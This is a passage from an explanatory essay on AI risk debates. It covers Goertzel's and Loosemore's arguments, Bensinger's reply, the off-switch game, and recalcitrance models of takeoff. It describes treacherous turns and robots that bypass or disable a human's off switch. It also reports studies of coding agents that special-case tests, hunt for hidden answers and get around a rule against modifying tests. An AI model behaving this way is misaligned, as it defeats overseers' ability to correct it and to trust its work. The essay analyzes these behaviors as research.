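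In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate online by late June 2026, the podcast host Liron Shapira got Goertzel to separate three claims. Goertzel thinks it is probably true that some possible AI combines great intelligence with terrible values. He is less sure that such AIs make up a large share of the possible ones. The third claim is that someone will actually build one, and he thinks this is the only claim that matters. He still calls the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading" because, in his view, its defenders talk about the first claim instead.

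He also told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty. This concession matters because, if intelligence does not repair bad values, the outcome depends on the values an AGI starts with and whether it keeps them. Goertzel compares giving an AGI good values to raising children, which he considers not that hard, having raised three who are now adults and "pretty nice people". When Shapira objected that much of a child's compassion is innate, Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it is. Engineers would have to build that capacity into an AGI before good parenting could bring it out.

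### Why he doubts that a proof is possible

SIAI wanted a proof that an AI's goals would survive millions of changes to its own code. Goertzel's first objection is that such a proof would apply to an abstract computer, while a real computer obeys the laws of physics. Physicists have revised those laws before, and another revision could make the proof irrelevant. He adds that no proof can rule out aliens who are waiting for humans to reach an IQ of 333 before eating everyone.

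In practice, this is a weak objection to proofs. Chip engineers rely on proofs even though physics is incomplete, and the aliens would be just as dangerous to people who had never built an AGI.

His next objection is that nobody knows what to prove. Even if a mathematician showed that every system with a certain architecture will achieve its goal *G*, someone would still have to write down a *G* that means "safe" or "friendly to humans". Goertzel thinks this may be infeasible, because human values are "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and people grasp them mostly through experience and empathy, not through explicit statements. He regards Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for getting values into an AI, as good science fiction. He admits that his own alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, is neither guaranteed to work nor neatly formalized. He expects an AGI to learn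 values best by dealing with people in real life, and the results of that process are hard to guarantee.

Goertzel's remaining objection is about computing power. He doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would never stray far from its initial goal, unless the AGI used far more computation than is feasible. He made a related point to Muehlhauser, who wanted to base an AI on probability theory. The standard arguments that probability theory is the correct way to reason rest on the assumption, among others, that a reasoner will reach the same estimate by every possible route, which only a mind with unlimited computing power can do. Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that limited minds can still approximate. Goertzel answered that no theorem establishes which approximation is best when resources are very tight.

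Goertzel suspects, based on neuroscience and his own design work, that limited computing power would also force an AGI to be partly unpredictable. Even if he is right, a proof of safety might still be possible. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program will only make legal moves without being able to predict which ones it will choose.

The difficulty of defining *G* is therefore his most serious objection, and Yudkowsky largely shares it. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that the bottleneck is "formalizing the relevant aspects of the human world", since language models have become good at working with proof-checking software and his own AGI designs already have concise formal descriptions. Nobody has a workable one for human society. He said that even much easier projects are short of money, and gave the example of a friend who is trying to formalize all known mathematics but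 can't pay for the server time.

Goertzel's tone toward provable safety also hardened for a while. In 2010 he had called it infeasible. In May 2024 he responded to a paper called *Toward Guaranteed Safe AI* with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. Seven months later, he published new mathematics on how an AGI might keep its goals.

### GOLEM and the search for stable goals

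Goertzel had worked on that problem for years. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel, 2008) describes "goal drift", in which an AGI revises its own code many times and, as an unintended result, ends up with a different top-level goal from the one it started with. He said then that he had found new ways to formalize the problem but had not solved it.

His most ambitious answer is a design called GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. (It is unrelated to Muehlhauser and Helm's Golem Genie.) He had sketched it by the time of the Scary Idea post, and a journal published the full version four years later. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, describes an outer structure that can wrap around many kinds of AGI system. A powerful narrow AI inside this structure estimates probabilities. He wanted a system that could improve itself enormously and would be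 "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

In 2010 Goertzel called GOLEM a possible path to provably safe AGI and said it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything SIAI had made public. But he calls his argument for it informal, and he concludes only that the system "may" be able to preserve its goals. He also described GOLEM as "horribly computationally inefficient" compared with OpenCog, the system he was trying to build, and in 2012 he did not know whether anyone would ever be able to build GOLEM. The design illustrates his argument about computing power well, but one impractical design can't show that every provable design will be impractical.

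The newer work is more formal. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looks for AGI systems that can upgrade themselves in ways earlier versions could not have foreseen, while certain critical features stay the same. He told Shapira that he could support this stability with fixed-point theorems. A fixed point is a value that a rule leaves unchanged. For the rule "halve the number and add 1", the fixed point is 2. Starting from 10, the rule gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, getting closer to 2 at each step. If self-modification acted on an AGI's goals in a similar way, a compassionate system would stay compassionate through any number of upgrades, and small errors would shrink instead of adding up.

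A rule can have more than one stable state, however. Goertzel describes a "basin" of compassionate AGIs, like a valley where a ball settles, and wants people to build the first AGI well inside it. A ball that starts in another valley will settle there just as firmly, which is consistent with Goertzel not having shown that a nasty AGI would become less nasty.

The results also apply only to systems above a certain level of intelligence. Goertzel explains that a system close to superintelligence could simulate the relevant part of the world to predict the effects of a change to its code, and reject the change if it would damage its goals. A system at roughly human level can't model itself or its surroundings well enough to do this. He says that MIRI's researchers similarly proved attractive results about machines with almost unlimited computing power, but could conclude little from them about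 systems barely large enough to be generally intelligent.

Goertzel's view has changed considerably since 2015, when he agreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that a self-modifying AGI with human-friendly goals would probably abandon them eventually. This did not trouble him much, because he had come to see minds as "open-ended" systems that outgrow their goals, much as children become interested in completely new things. He thought people should ask how to take part in an AGI's growth instead of how to guarantee that it would keep its first goals forever. He still thinks an AGI will grow in this way, but he now argues that its compassion is likely to survive.

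### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel proposed in 2010 that researchers build early-stage AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, because he thought theory alone would not be enough. Researchers would study how these systems behave ethically and how they think, and combine the results with theory until they had a solid account of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as creating an AI capable of a hard takeoff or pausing AGI development because of the risks.

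It might also build an "AGI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would watch over them and keep dangerous technologies, including more advanced AGI, under control. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in a paper that building a Nanny would probably require solving the problem of stable goals first. Goertzel disagreed because he thought engineers could make one well above human level without designing it to rewrite itself radically. Muehlhauser answered that advanced AIs would try to improve themselves whatever their designers intended. In 2015 Goertzel acknowledged that a Nanny would be a kind of police state, though he hoped for a compassionate one.

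A pause is on the list, but it fits badly with his other views. In the same post, he writes that the human race will not voluntarily halt technological progress, and in 2015 he thought that stopping all advanced technologies would take a global police state, which probably wouldn't work. By 2026 he regarded a benevolent world government that sets the pace of AGI as pleasant science fiction. If he is right about all this, researchers could discover that AGI is too dangerous to keep developing, and nobody could act on the discovery.

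Goertzel has begun these experiments on a small scale. His team's OmegaClaw is a software agent that combines a language model with a separate long-term memory and some logical reasoning, and it can rewrite its own code during a conversation. He told Shapira that it sometimes misunderstands what a user wants and does the wrong thing. Occasionally it has changed its code so badly that it stopped working. The team learned from this and changed the design so that the agent copies itself and tests each change on the copy first.

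Goertzel has learned less about ethics from OmegaClaw so far. When he spoke to Shapira, his team had not yet added the goal system that is supposed to make the agent beneficial. *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes an agent that prompted him to write a mathematical paper on honesty, then read the paper, related it to a record of its own past behavior, and modified itself accordingly. The anecdote is striking, but showing that the agent became more honest would require comparing its behavior before and after the change.

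### Whether unpredictability calls for more caution

Someone could accept all of Goertzel's doubts about proof and conclude, unlike him, that perhaps nobody should build a superintelligence, because nobody can show that it will be safe or predict what it will do.

Goertzel's main answer is that holding back is dangerous too. People die of diseases that AGI might cure, and other technologies may threaten human survival in ways that AGI could help to prevent. This is a fair point, and it means weighing one risk against the other. But Goertzel doesn't think anyone can estimate either risk, and if he is right, the comparison doesn't favor going ahead. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he said there was no rational way to work it out and jokingly offered "π percent". In 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he had a strong intuition that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but could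 argue only that this was plausible.

He also argued to Muehlhauser that in a democratic society a rough intuition is enough to start a project, while banning one takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This seems right as a description of politics. It works best as a guide to what people ought to do when those who try something suffer most of the harm if it fails, but an AGI that wiped out humanity would kill people who had never agreed to the attempt.

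In 2015 Goertzel imagined a caveman warning his friends that farming could kill everybody. He writes that the caveman might have been right about the possibility, but that humanity did not get beyond apehood by being cautious. The comparison leaves out that early farming could fail in one valley while people elsewhere survived and learned from it. Goertzel also quotes the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which defends the freedom to innovate, but More also wants protective measures to be proportional to the size of the possible harm, which is largest in the case of extinction.

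Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop if given a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. That is a lenient standard. An engineer should stop filling a reservoir long before someone shows that the dam will probably burst. SIAI's demand for a proof is very strict by comparison, since people fly in airliners and take medicines that have been tested but not proved safe. Goertzel wants to rely on tests for AGI too. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much people can learn from the tests.

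### From weak systems to strong ones

Bostrom thinks they can tell very little. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. He concludes that trial and error is of limited use in learning to control a superintelligence, although it will probably play a large part in building one.

Goertzel admits he can't rule out a treacherous turn, but he sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests studying AIs below human level to find out when agents tend to turn, and whether a close, good relationship with their makers makes this less likely. It could be useful, for example, to put a weak agent in a simulated world where it gains power over others and see what it does. But the result wouldn't settle what a much more capable system would do, especially if that system could tell a simulation from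 reality.

Goertzel's own mathematics has a similar problem. His theorems describe systems near superintelligence and don't apply to those at human level, while his experiments study systems below human level and their results may not apply to more intelligent ones. This leaves a gap between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He told Shapira that the greatest risks lie in that period, because rival leaders and armies will be trying to control systems about as smart as they are.

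He also expects this period to be much shorter than he once implied. By 2012 he had written the article "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", and in 2015 he thought the gap between human-level AGI and a world-transforming change would be significantly less than 16 years. In 2026 he expected human-level AGI to arrive probably around 2029, and a massive jump in ability to follow within six to 12 months. He said the jump might take only a week if the AGI were not cautious about altering itself. He expects the AGI to make its own software ten or a hundred times more efficient, and then to make a similar gain from better chips over the next year or two.

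The 2010 plan assumed that researchers would have years or decades to develop a theory from early systems. They could still learn a great deal before anyone builds a human-level system, and Goertzel is right that they will know more then than they do now. But they would have only months to study the first such systems, and a theory that proved wrong at that point would be very hard to correct in time.

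This has not made him want to slow down. Shapira asked him to imagine a dial that would halve the time to every breakthrough in AI, for all research groups. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expects his own group to reach AGI before the big technology companies and the Chinese government. He also says he doesn't aim to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, and is counting on volunteers to write open-source code and lend processing power from their phones and laptops.

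## Loosemore's case: a superintelligence that never doubts itself is a contradiction

Goertzel thinks someone could build the machine that SIAI feared, though he sees no good reason to expect it. Richard Loosemore thinks the idea of such a machine makes no sense. He accepts that AI may advance quickly, and he co-wrote "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" with Goertzel. Loosemore presented his argument in a 2014 symposium paper and published a longer version that July.

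### The nanny and the smiley faces

Loosemore gives the scenarios he attacks mocking names. His "Gobbling Psychopath" is the resource-hungry AI that Omohundro describes. The "Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip" scenario comes from a 2012 New Yorker article by Gary Marcus, who warned that an all-powerful computer that aims to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. In a similar example from Muehlhauser, a superintelligence that aims to maximize happiness finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are.

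Loosemore thinks these stories describe the machine inconsistently. It is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet it believes that being good to people might mean forcing them into something they violently oppose. If a person proposed the jars, he says, most of us would question that person's sanity. He finds it odd to think a machine could propose the same thing and still be superintelligent.

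The "Smiley Tiling Berserker" comes from a long dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building machines whose "primary, innate emotion" would be unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would punish them.

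Loosemore dates the dispute from 2006, but it had begun by May 2003, when Hibbard answered an objection from Yudkowsky on a mailing list. Yudkowsky had written that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine, and that it would appear to work until it could replace people with them. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft replaced the mannequins with molecular smiley faces. A neural network that had learned to recognize smiling people might put a tiny picture of a smile in the same category, and an AI that used the network as its goal might cover the galaxy with such pictures.

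In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky's AI is smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He added that even the simple networks of the time could learn the difference. Loosemore thought this objection was exactly right, and his own argument grew out of it.

In an email to Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that nobody gives an AI its goal code to review and reject if it looks wrong, because the AI "*is* the code". He argued that while the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never get a chance to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the trainers' frowns. Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem and was relying on specific examples such as primitive neural networks.

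Yudkowsky tried to show that the problem was general in an essay called *Magical Categories*. He retells a story, which he could never trace to a source, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. The network learned from 50 photos with tanks and 50 without, then sorted 100 new photos perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

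He also calculates that a black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts every possible picture into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of these concepts, and the AI's built-in way of generalizing determines which one it learns.

Hibbard was right on the narrow point. Neural networks generalize much more like people than this count might suggest, and today's chatbots easily tell a smiley from a face. But Yudkowsky also considers an AI that has learned exactly what Hibbard means by a smile. Once it was powerful enough, it could get the most smiles by taking people's faces, wiring them into permanent grins and making copies. Hibbard's point about recognizing faces doesn't answer this case, because the AI already knows what a smile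 is.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore traces all these scenarios to Canonical Logical AI, the design with explicit statements and a separate goal component. He allows it to use a neural network for peripheral tasks such as processing images, so it could include Yudkowsky's smile detector.

The simplest logic engine starts from axioms and adds only what it can prove from them. Engineers relax this in many ways, so that a system can retract a belief or hold it with 80 percent confidence. According to Loosemore, however, people who write about doomsday assume that even a system with all these changes is like the simple engine in one respect, which is that it never checks whether its reasoning went wrong once it has reached a conclusion. He calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

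A system that follows the doctrine can be unsure whether it will rain, but it cannot treat strong evidence against one of its conclusions as a sign that its own reasoning has failed. In the longer version of the paper, Loosemore contrasts this with ordinary practice, in which developers routinely build sanity checks into their systems.

He argues that any AI as intelligent as its makers would know that it can be wrong, for five reasons:

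1. Many of its abstract symbols have no clear reference. If it reaches a conclusion about "infelicity", it can't point to something in the world and be sure that this is an infelicity.
2. New information can always overturn what it knows.
3. The probabilities it uses contain errors that it can't avoid.
4. Its reasoning methods may be under constant revision, and an update can change its conclusions in unexpected ways, especially when the reasoning is long or very abstract.
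5. It has limited resources, so it has to cut its searches short, and the answer can depend on exactly where it stops.

Loosemore then imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning can go badly wrong and that the dopamine plan is a perfect example. He says the scenario works only if the nanny replies "I don't care". It would know that it makes mistakes and have overwhelming evidence that it had made one here, yet it would act as though its conclusion were certain. He calls this a flagrant inconsistency at the machine's core.

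Loosemore also doesn't see how the machine could have become superintelligent. If it ignores inconvenient evidence about the drip, it presumably spent "its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt". He suspects that logic-based designs are too rigid to reach even human-level intelligence.

If engineers did get close with such a design, he expects them to ask the AI to help improve it. The AI would notice the contradiction, predict that it would become unstable, and recommend a new design that takes as much context into account as possible. It would do this to keep itself stable, even if it shared no human values. Loosemore concludes that even the worst-designed AI of this kind would never become one of the monsters.

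### Swarm relaxation

The new design would be Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, the kind Loosemore prefers, which looks for the answer that best fits many weak constraints at once. Reading bad handwriting is a bit like this. A mark could be an "a" or a "u", the letters around it suggest one word, and the rest of the sentence suggests another. No clue is decisive, but the reader chooses the word that fits most of them, and a single smudge rarely ruins the result.

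Loosemore wants motivation to work in the same way. The goal "make people happy" would be connected to everything else the system had learned about happiness, including that people want a say in it, so it would not be a formula that could fail at a single point. A plan to drug everyone might satisfy a few of these constraints but would conflict with so many others that the system would not settle on it. He sees logic-based AI and swarm systems as ends of a continuum. As engineers add more and better sanity checks to a logic-based AI, the checks do more of its work, until they do all of it, as in a swarm system.

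This is a plausible account of why such a system would rarely misunderstand people, but it doesn't show that the system would be kind. Weak constraints can settle into a stable state that includes cruel aims, and some of the seven billion people Loosemore cites as working examples have been murderers and tyrants. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet built a whole AGI in this way, so its inherent stability was a prediction.

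Loosemore's claims about the redesign became more modest. The 2014 conference paper says the AI would modify itself "to make itself safe". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later version of the essay, he expects it to become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky had argued against this kind of objection in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*. In a passage Loosemore quotes, he writes that even competent programmers slip into imagining an AI as a "ghost-in-the-machine". They picture an agent that already has sensible desires and receives its code as instructions, which it can reinterpret if the programmer made a mistake. Yudkowsky argues that no such agent exists apart from the code.

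Loosemore answers that the machine needs no ghost to check the AI's plans, because programmers could write code that compares those plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but had also warned that an AI whose goal was to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check its plans would carry out that plan before checking it. He thinks Yudkowsky has tacitly ranked efficiency above every other goal, when programmers could rank it lower.

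Loosemore and Yudkowsky are talking about different instructions. A machine told to maximize satisfaction has reason to increase it by any available means. "Ask before you act" limits what the machine may do, and Loosemore is right that a machine with this limit would have to ask about the brain surgery first. But the programmers would still have to define what counts as asking. A machine that chose its words to get a "yes" would technically have asked, and Yudkowsky warned that people can get the checking code wrong too.

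Rob Bensinger, the main writer of MIRI's *The Problem*, gave the reply its best-known form in 2013, answering an earlier essay by Loosemore. His slogan was that the genie knows, but doesn't care. Bensinger points out that when a wish goes wrong, the genie may have understood it perfectly and had a different goal, though people assume it was stupid, weak or malicious. A superintelligence would have an accurate picture of what people want, but nothing guarantees that its goals would refer to what they want.

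Humans are in a similar position with respect to evolution. They know natural selection gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, and they use contraception without feeling they have made an error. Learning more about evolution doesn't make them want larger families.

Bensinger also explains why programmers can't just tell the machine to do what they mean. They have to write its first, weak version before it can understand such an instruction, and the superintelligence it later becomes can't go back and tell them how to write that version. If their definition of friendliness is slightly wrong, the superintelligence will understand the mistake but have no reason to fix it.

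This part of his argument has aged less well. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of text before shaping their behavior, so a model can understand "be kind" long before it has any power. Anthropic has used a model's understanding of written principles to train it. Developers still have to make the model act on what it understands, but they no longer have to define kindness in code.

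The distinction between knowing and caring also answers Loosemore's argument about the machine's early development. A wrong belief about bridges shows up when a bridge falls, and a machine that never learned from such failures would stay weak. But the machine measures success by its goal, so a wrong goal causes no such failures. It could spend years correcting its mistakes in physics, programming and psychology without changing the goal.

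Ordinary blunders may also be weaker evidence about a system's intelligence than Loosemore assumes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI systems can be expected to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

Loosemore was not persuaded. In later exchanges he said that the doctrine was his label for behavior his opponents themselves predict. In their scenario, the AI derives a plan from a goal statement, learns of massive evidence that the plan is inconsistent with that statement, and carries out the plan anyway because it sticks to the literal reading. He also reported that, at the meeting where he presented the paper, Omohundro agreed without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in the AIs they were all discussing.

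This rejoinder makes it easier to show that his opponents assume the doctrine, but harder to show that the doctrine is contradictory. In the longer 2014 version, the nanny doesn't care because it thinks its conclusions must be correct, and that belief would be irrational in a machine that knows it makes mistakes. In the conference version, the nanny says only that it doesn't care, which is how Bensinger's genie behaves. A machine can believe its makers didn't want something and do it anyway without holding contradictory beliefs.

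Whether the nanny is inconsistent depends on what its goal is. If the goal is to make humans happy, in the ordinary sense of those words, then the nanny has misread it. The protests are evidence of the misreading, and a machine that ignored them would be as foolish as Loosemore says. But the goal might be a formula that measures dopamine, with "make humans happy" being only the programmers' description of it. In that case the protests show that the description was wrong, and the nanny can accept this and continue. As Yudkowsky puts it in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted".

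The machine with the dopamine formula is coherent, so Loosemore's charge of incoherence fails, but coherence doesn't make the machine likely. Bensinger's reply describes a system that maximizes a fixed goal, and an AI with a different design might treat its makers' objections as a reason to change course.

### The off-switch game

A simple mathematical model shows what kind of doubt would make a machine do that. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take the action it has in mind at once, bypassing the human's control, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

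Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. On average, acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If she knows which case is true, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot's next best choice is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so it gains 6 by leaving the decision to her. It has no reason to disable the switch, because she will use it only when the action would be bad.

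If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by deferring, because waiting and acting are both worth 10. Any chance that she will make a mistake then gives it a reason to bypass her. The last column below shows what happens if she makes the wrong choice one time in 20.

| The robot's belief about the action | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who errs 1 time in 20 |
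|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The unsure robot still defers to the fallible human, while the nearly certain one overrides her even though it admits it could be wrong. Sometimes overriding is the right choice. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

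For the robot to value the switch, it must be unsure what the human wants. Suppose a robot instead has the fixed goal of producing smiles and is unsure how many its plan will produce. It expects four on average. The human vetoes half of its plans, for reasons unrelated to the number of smiles. If the robot waits for her decision, it can expect only two smiles, so it acts at once. It can have all the doubt about facts that Loosemore describes and still have no reason to value the switch.

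Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note an exception, in which a robot could know exactly what the human values but lack some vital fact that she has. Her veto would then give the robot useful information, but only because the robot already wants what she wants.

Most of Loosemore's five reasons concern facts and reasoning, so by themselves they would not make the smile robot defer. His point about unclear symbols is more promising. If a machine's goal includes the word "happiness" and the machine isn't sure what the word refers to, people's protests can help it find out. But someone has to build the machine to treat people's use of the word as the standard.

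The same is true of the robot in the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the principles behind such models, the first of which is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The robot is unsure what those preferences are but never doubts that it should satisfy them. Designers who could reliably install that objective would already have solved much of the problem that worries Yudkowsky.

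A robot that has the right objective can also fail to defer to the human. If it can learn about the human's preferences in some other way, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that a robot which starts with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality may still resist correction. A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show.

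### What neural networks do with a flawed score

Today's large neural networks are closer to Loosemore's second design, and they rarely misread a request as the genie would. A chatbot can explain why a dopamine drip is not what people mean by happiness.

But developers also train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores each attempt and training strengthens whatever raised the score. A coding model, for example, gets a high score when its program passes a set of tests. Even if the network doesn't take instructions literally, the score depends only on the tests, so training can also reward a program that passes them without solving the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, defines this "reward hacking" as improving a measured objective by exploiting gaps in it instead of improving the intended outcome.

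Writing the objective in ordinary language doesn't remove the gaps. Some developers score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes answers that satisfy a rubric's literal wording but violate its meaning.

Whether the models know what people intended matters for the dispute. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had instructions not to modify the tests and to flag any flawed test so that a human could step in. Some cheated anyway. Of 20 cases the researchers classified, 13 involved special-casing, or writing code that handles the tested examples without solving the general problem. Only one agent changed a test directly. Another remarked that it could not modify the tests, then created a missing file to get around the obstacle.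 It clearly knew the rule, though it may have persuaded itself that the rule allowed what it did.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each task three times. Gui had removed the answers, but nearly every model went looking for them. The models usually tried to solve the problem honestly first and began searching when they got stuck, mostly on the hardest tasks. Some recognized that they were in a test environment and carried on. Gui did not count routine browsing of a project's history as cheating, because an engineer who looks for an existing solution isn't always cheating.

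A model that starts with an honest attempt has evidently understood the task, but something other than that understanding determines what it does. This fits Bensinger's account better than Loosemore's. Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments where the answer was available, and doesn't regard it as a sign of intelligence.

Other studies also point to training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five unrelated to coding, where a model could score highly by doing something its instructions did not intend. Every model did so at a non-negligible rate in most settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, while letting a model reason for longer raised it only slightly. Countermeasures applied during use reduced the problem but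 did not eliminate it.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A related DeepSeek model without the same reinforcement learning had a rate of 0.6 percent, though *EvalSafetyGap* treats this comparison as only suggestive because it covers one family of models. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a finding that when 1 percent of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating, later reinforcement learning produced cheating on a massive scale.

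The zeros show that a capable model doesn't have to behave this way, since Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of the benchmark's tasks without an exploit. But they don't guarantee the same behavior in other situations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict whether it would cheat in another.

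Cheating on a coding test is far from pursuing a fixed goal against all opposition. Loosemore could also reply that he proposed a different kind of system, one whose motivation comes from many constraints with no single number in a pivotal role, whereas reinforcement learning trains a network to raise a single score. The finding that this training makes exploits more common fits his diagnosis well, but it is harder to reconcile with his optimism about the cure. He expected a system with enough context to notice when its plans conflicted with its makers' intentions and to side with its makers, yet some of today's models can state the rule and still look for a way around it.

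## Whether self-improvement would run away

The Scary Idea includes a hard takeoff, which can happen only if a system that is getting smarter doesn't find each further step too difficult. Bostrom's growth equation makes this precise:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. O is the effort put into improving the system, whether by human researchers or by the system itself. R is recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. With 10 units of effort a month and a recalcitrance of 5, the system gains 2 units of intelligence a month.

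Self-improvement raises O, because a smarter system can put more effort into improving itself. Growth then gets faster and faster if R stays the same, but a rise in R may cancel the extra effort.

### Constant and rising recalcitrance

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) provisionally accepted Bostrom's equation but objected that recalcitrance might well rise with intelligence. A system would probably make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

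Suppose that a system starts at I = 1 and that the total effort is 0.5I + 0.5. The constant 0.5 comes from human researchers and the rest from the system, so at the start they contribute equally. If recalcitrance is always 1, the equation becomes

dI/dt = 0.5I + 0.5, which gives I = 2e^(0.5t) − 1

After ten units of time, I is about 296. If recalcitrance is instead 0.5I + 0.5, it rises exactly as fast as the effort, so dI/dt is always 1 and I is only 11 after ten units of time. Both systems start with the same intelligence and growth rate.

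Benthall shows that whenever effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly, the speed of growth approaches a constant equal to the slope of effort divided by the slope of recalcitrance. He concludes that growth would be linear, with no intelligence explosion. But linear growth can still be very fast if recalcitrance rises slowly. The middle column below shows a system whose recalcitrance is 0.01I + 0.99, which also starts at 1.

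| Time | Recalcitrance always 1 | Recalcitrance 0.01I + 0.99 | Recalcitrance 0.5I + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 | 296 | 109 | 11 |

The system in the middle column is approaching linear growth, but at 50 times its original growth rate, and it is already more than 100 times as intelligent as when it started. People trying to keep control of it would care more about how far it got before they could react than about the eventual shape of the curve.

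### How steeply recalcitrance has to rise

A slightly more general version shows where the boundaries are. Let effort equal I, and let recalcitrance equal I to the power *g*. If *g* is 1, a system that becomes twice as intelligent finds the next unit twice as hard to gain. If *g* is 0, the difficulty never changes, and if *g* is negative, each unit is easier than the last. The equation is then

dI/dt = I / I^g = I^(1 − g)

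Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = (1 + gt)^(1/g), or I = e^t when *g* is 0.

| *g* | Kind of growth | I after ten units of time |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Infinite at time 1 | – |
| −0.5 | Infinite at time 2 | – |
| 0 | Exponential | 22,026 |
| 0.1 | Polynomial (tenth power of time) | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | Polynomial (square of time) | 36 |
| 1 | Linear | 11 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so a system with a negative *g* runs out of something the equation leaves out, such as electricity, before the date when the equation gives an infinite value. If *g* is above 0, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but a system with a *g* of 0.1 would alarm people almost as much as one growing exponentially. With a *g* near 1, progress would look more like the gradual approach that Goertzel expected.

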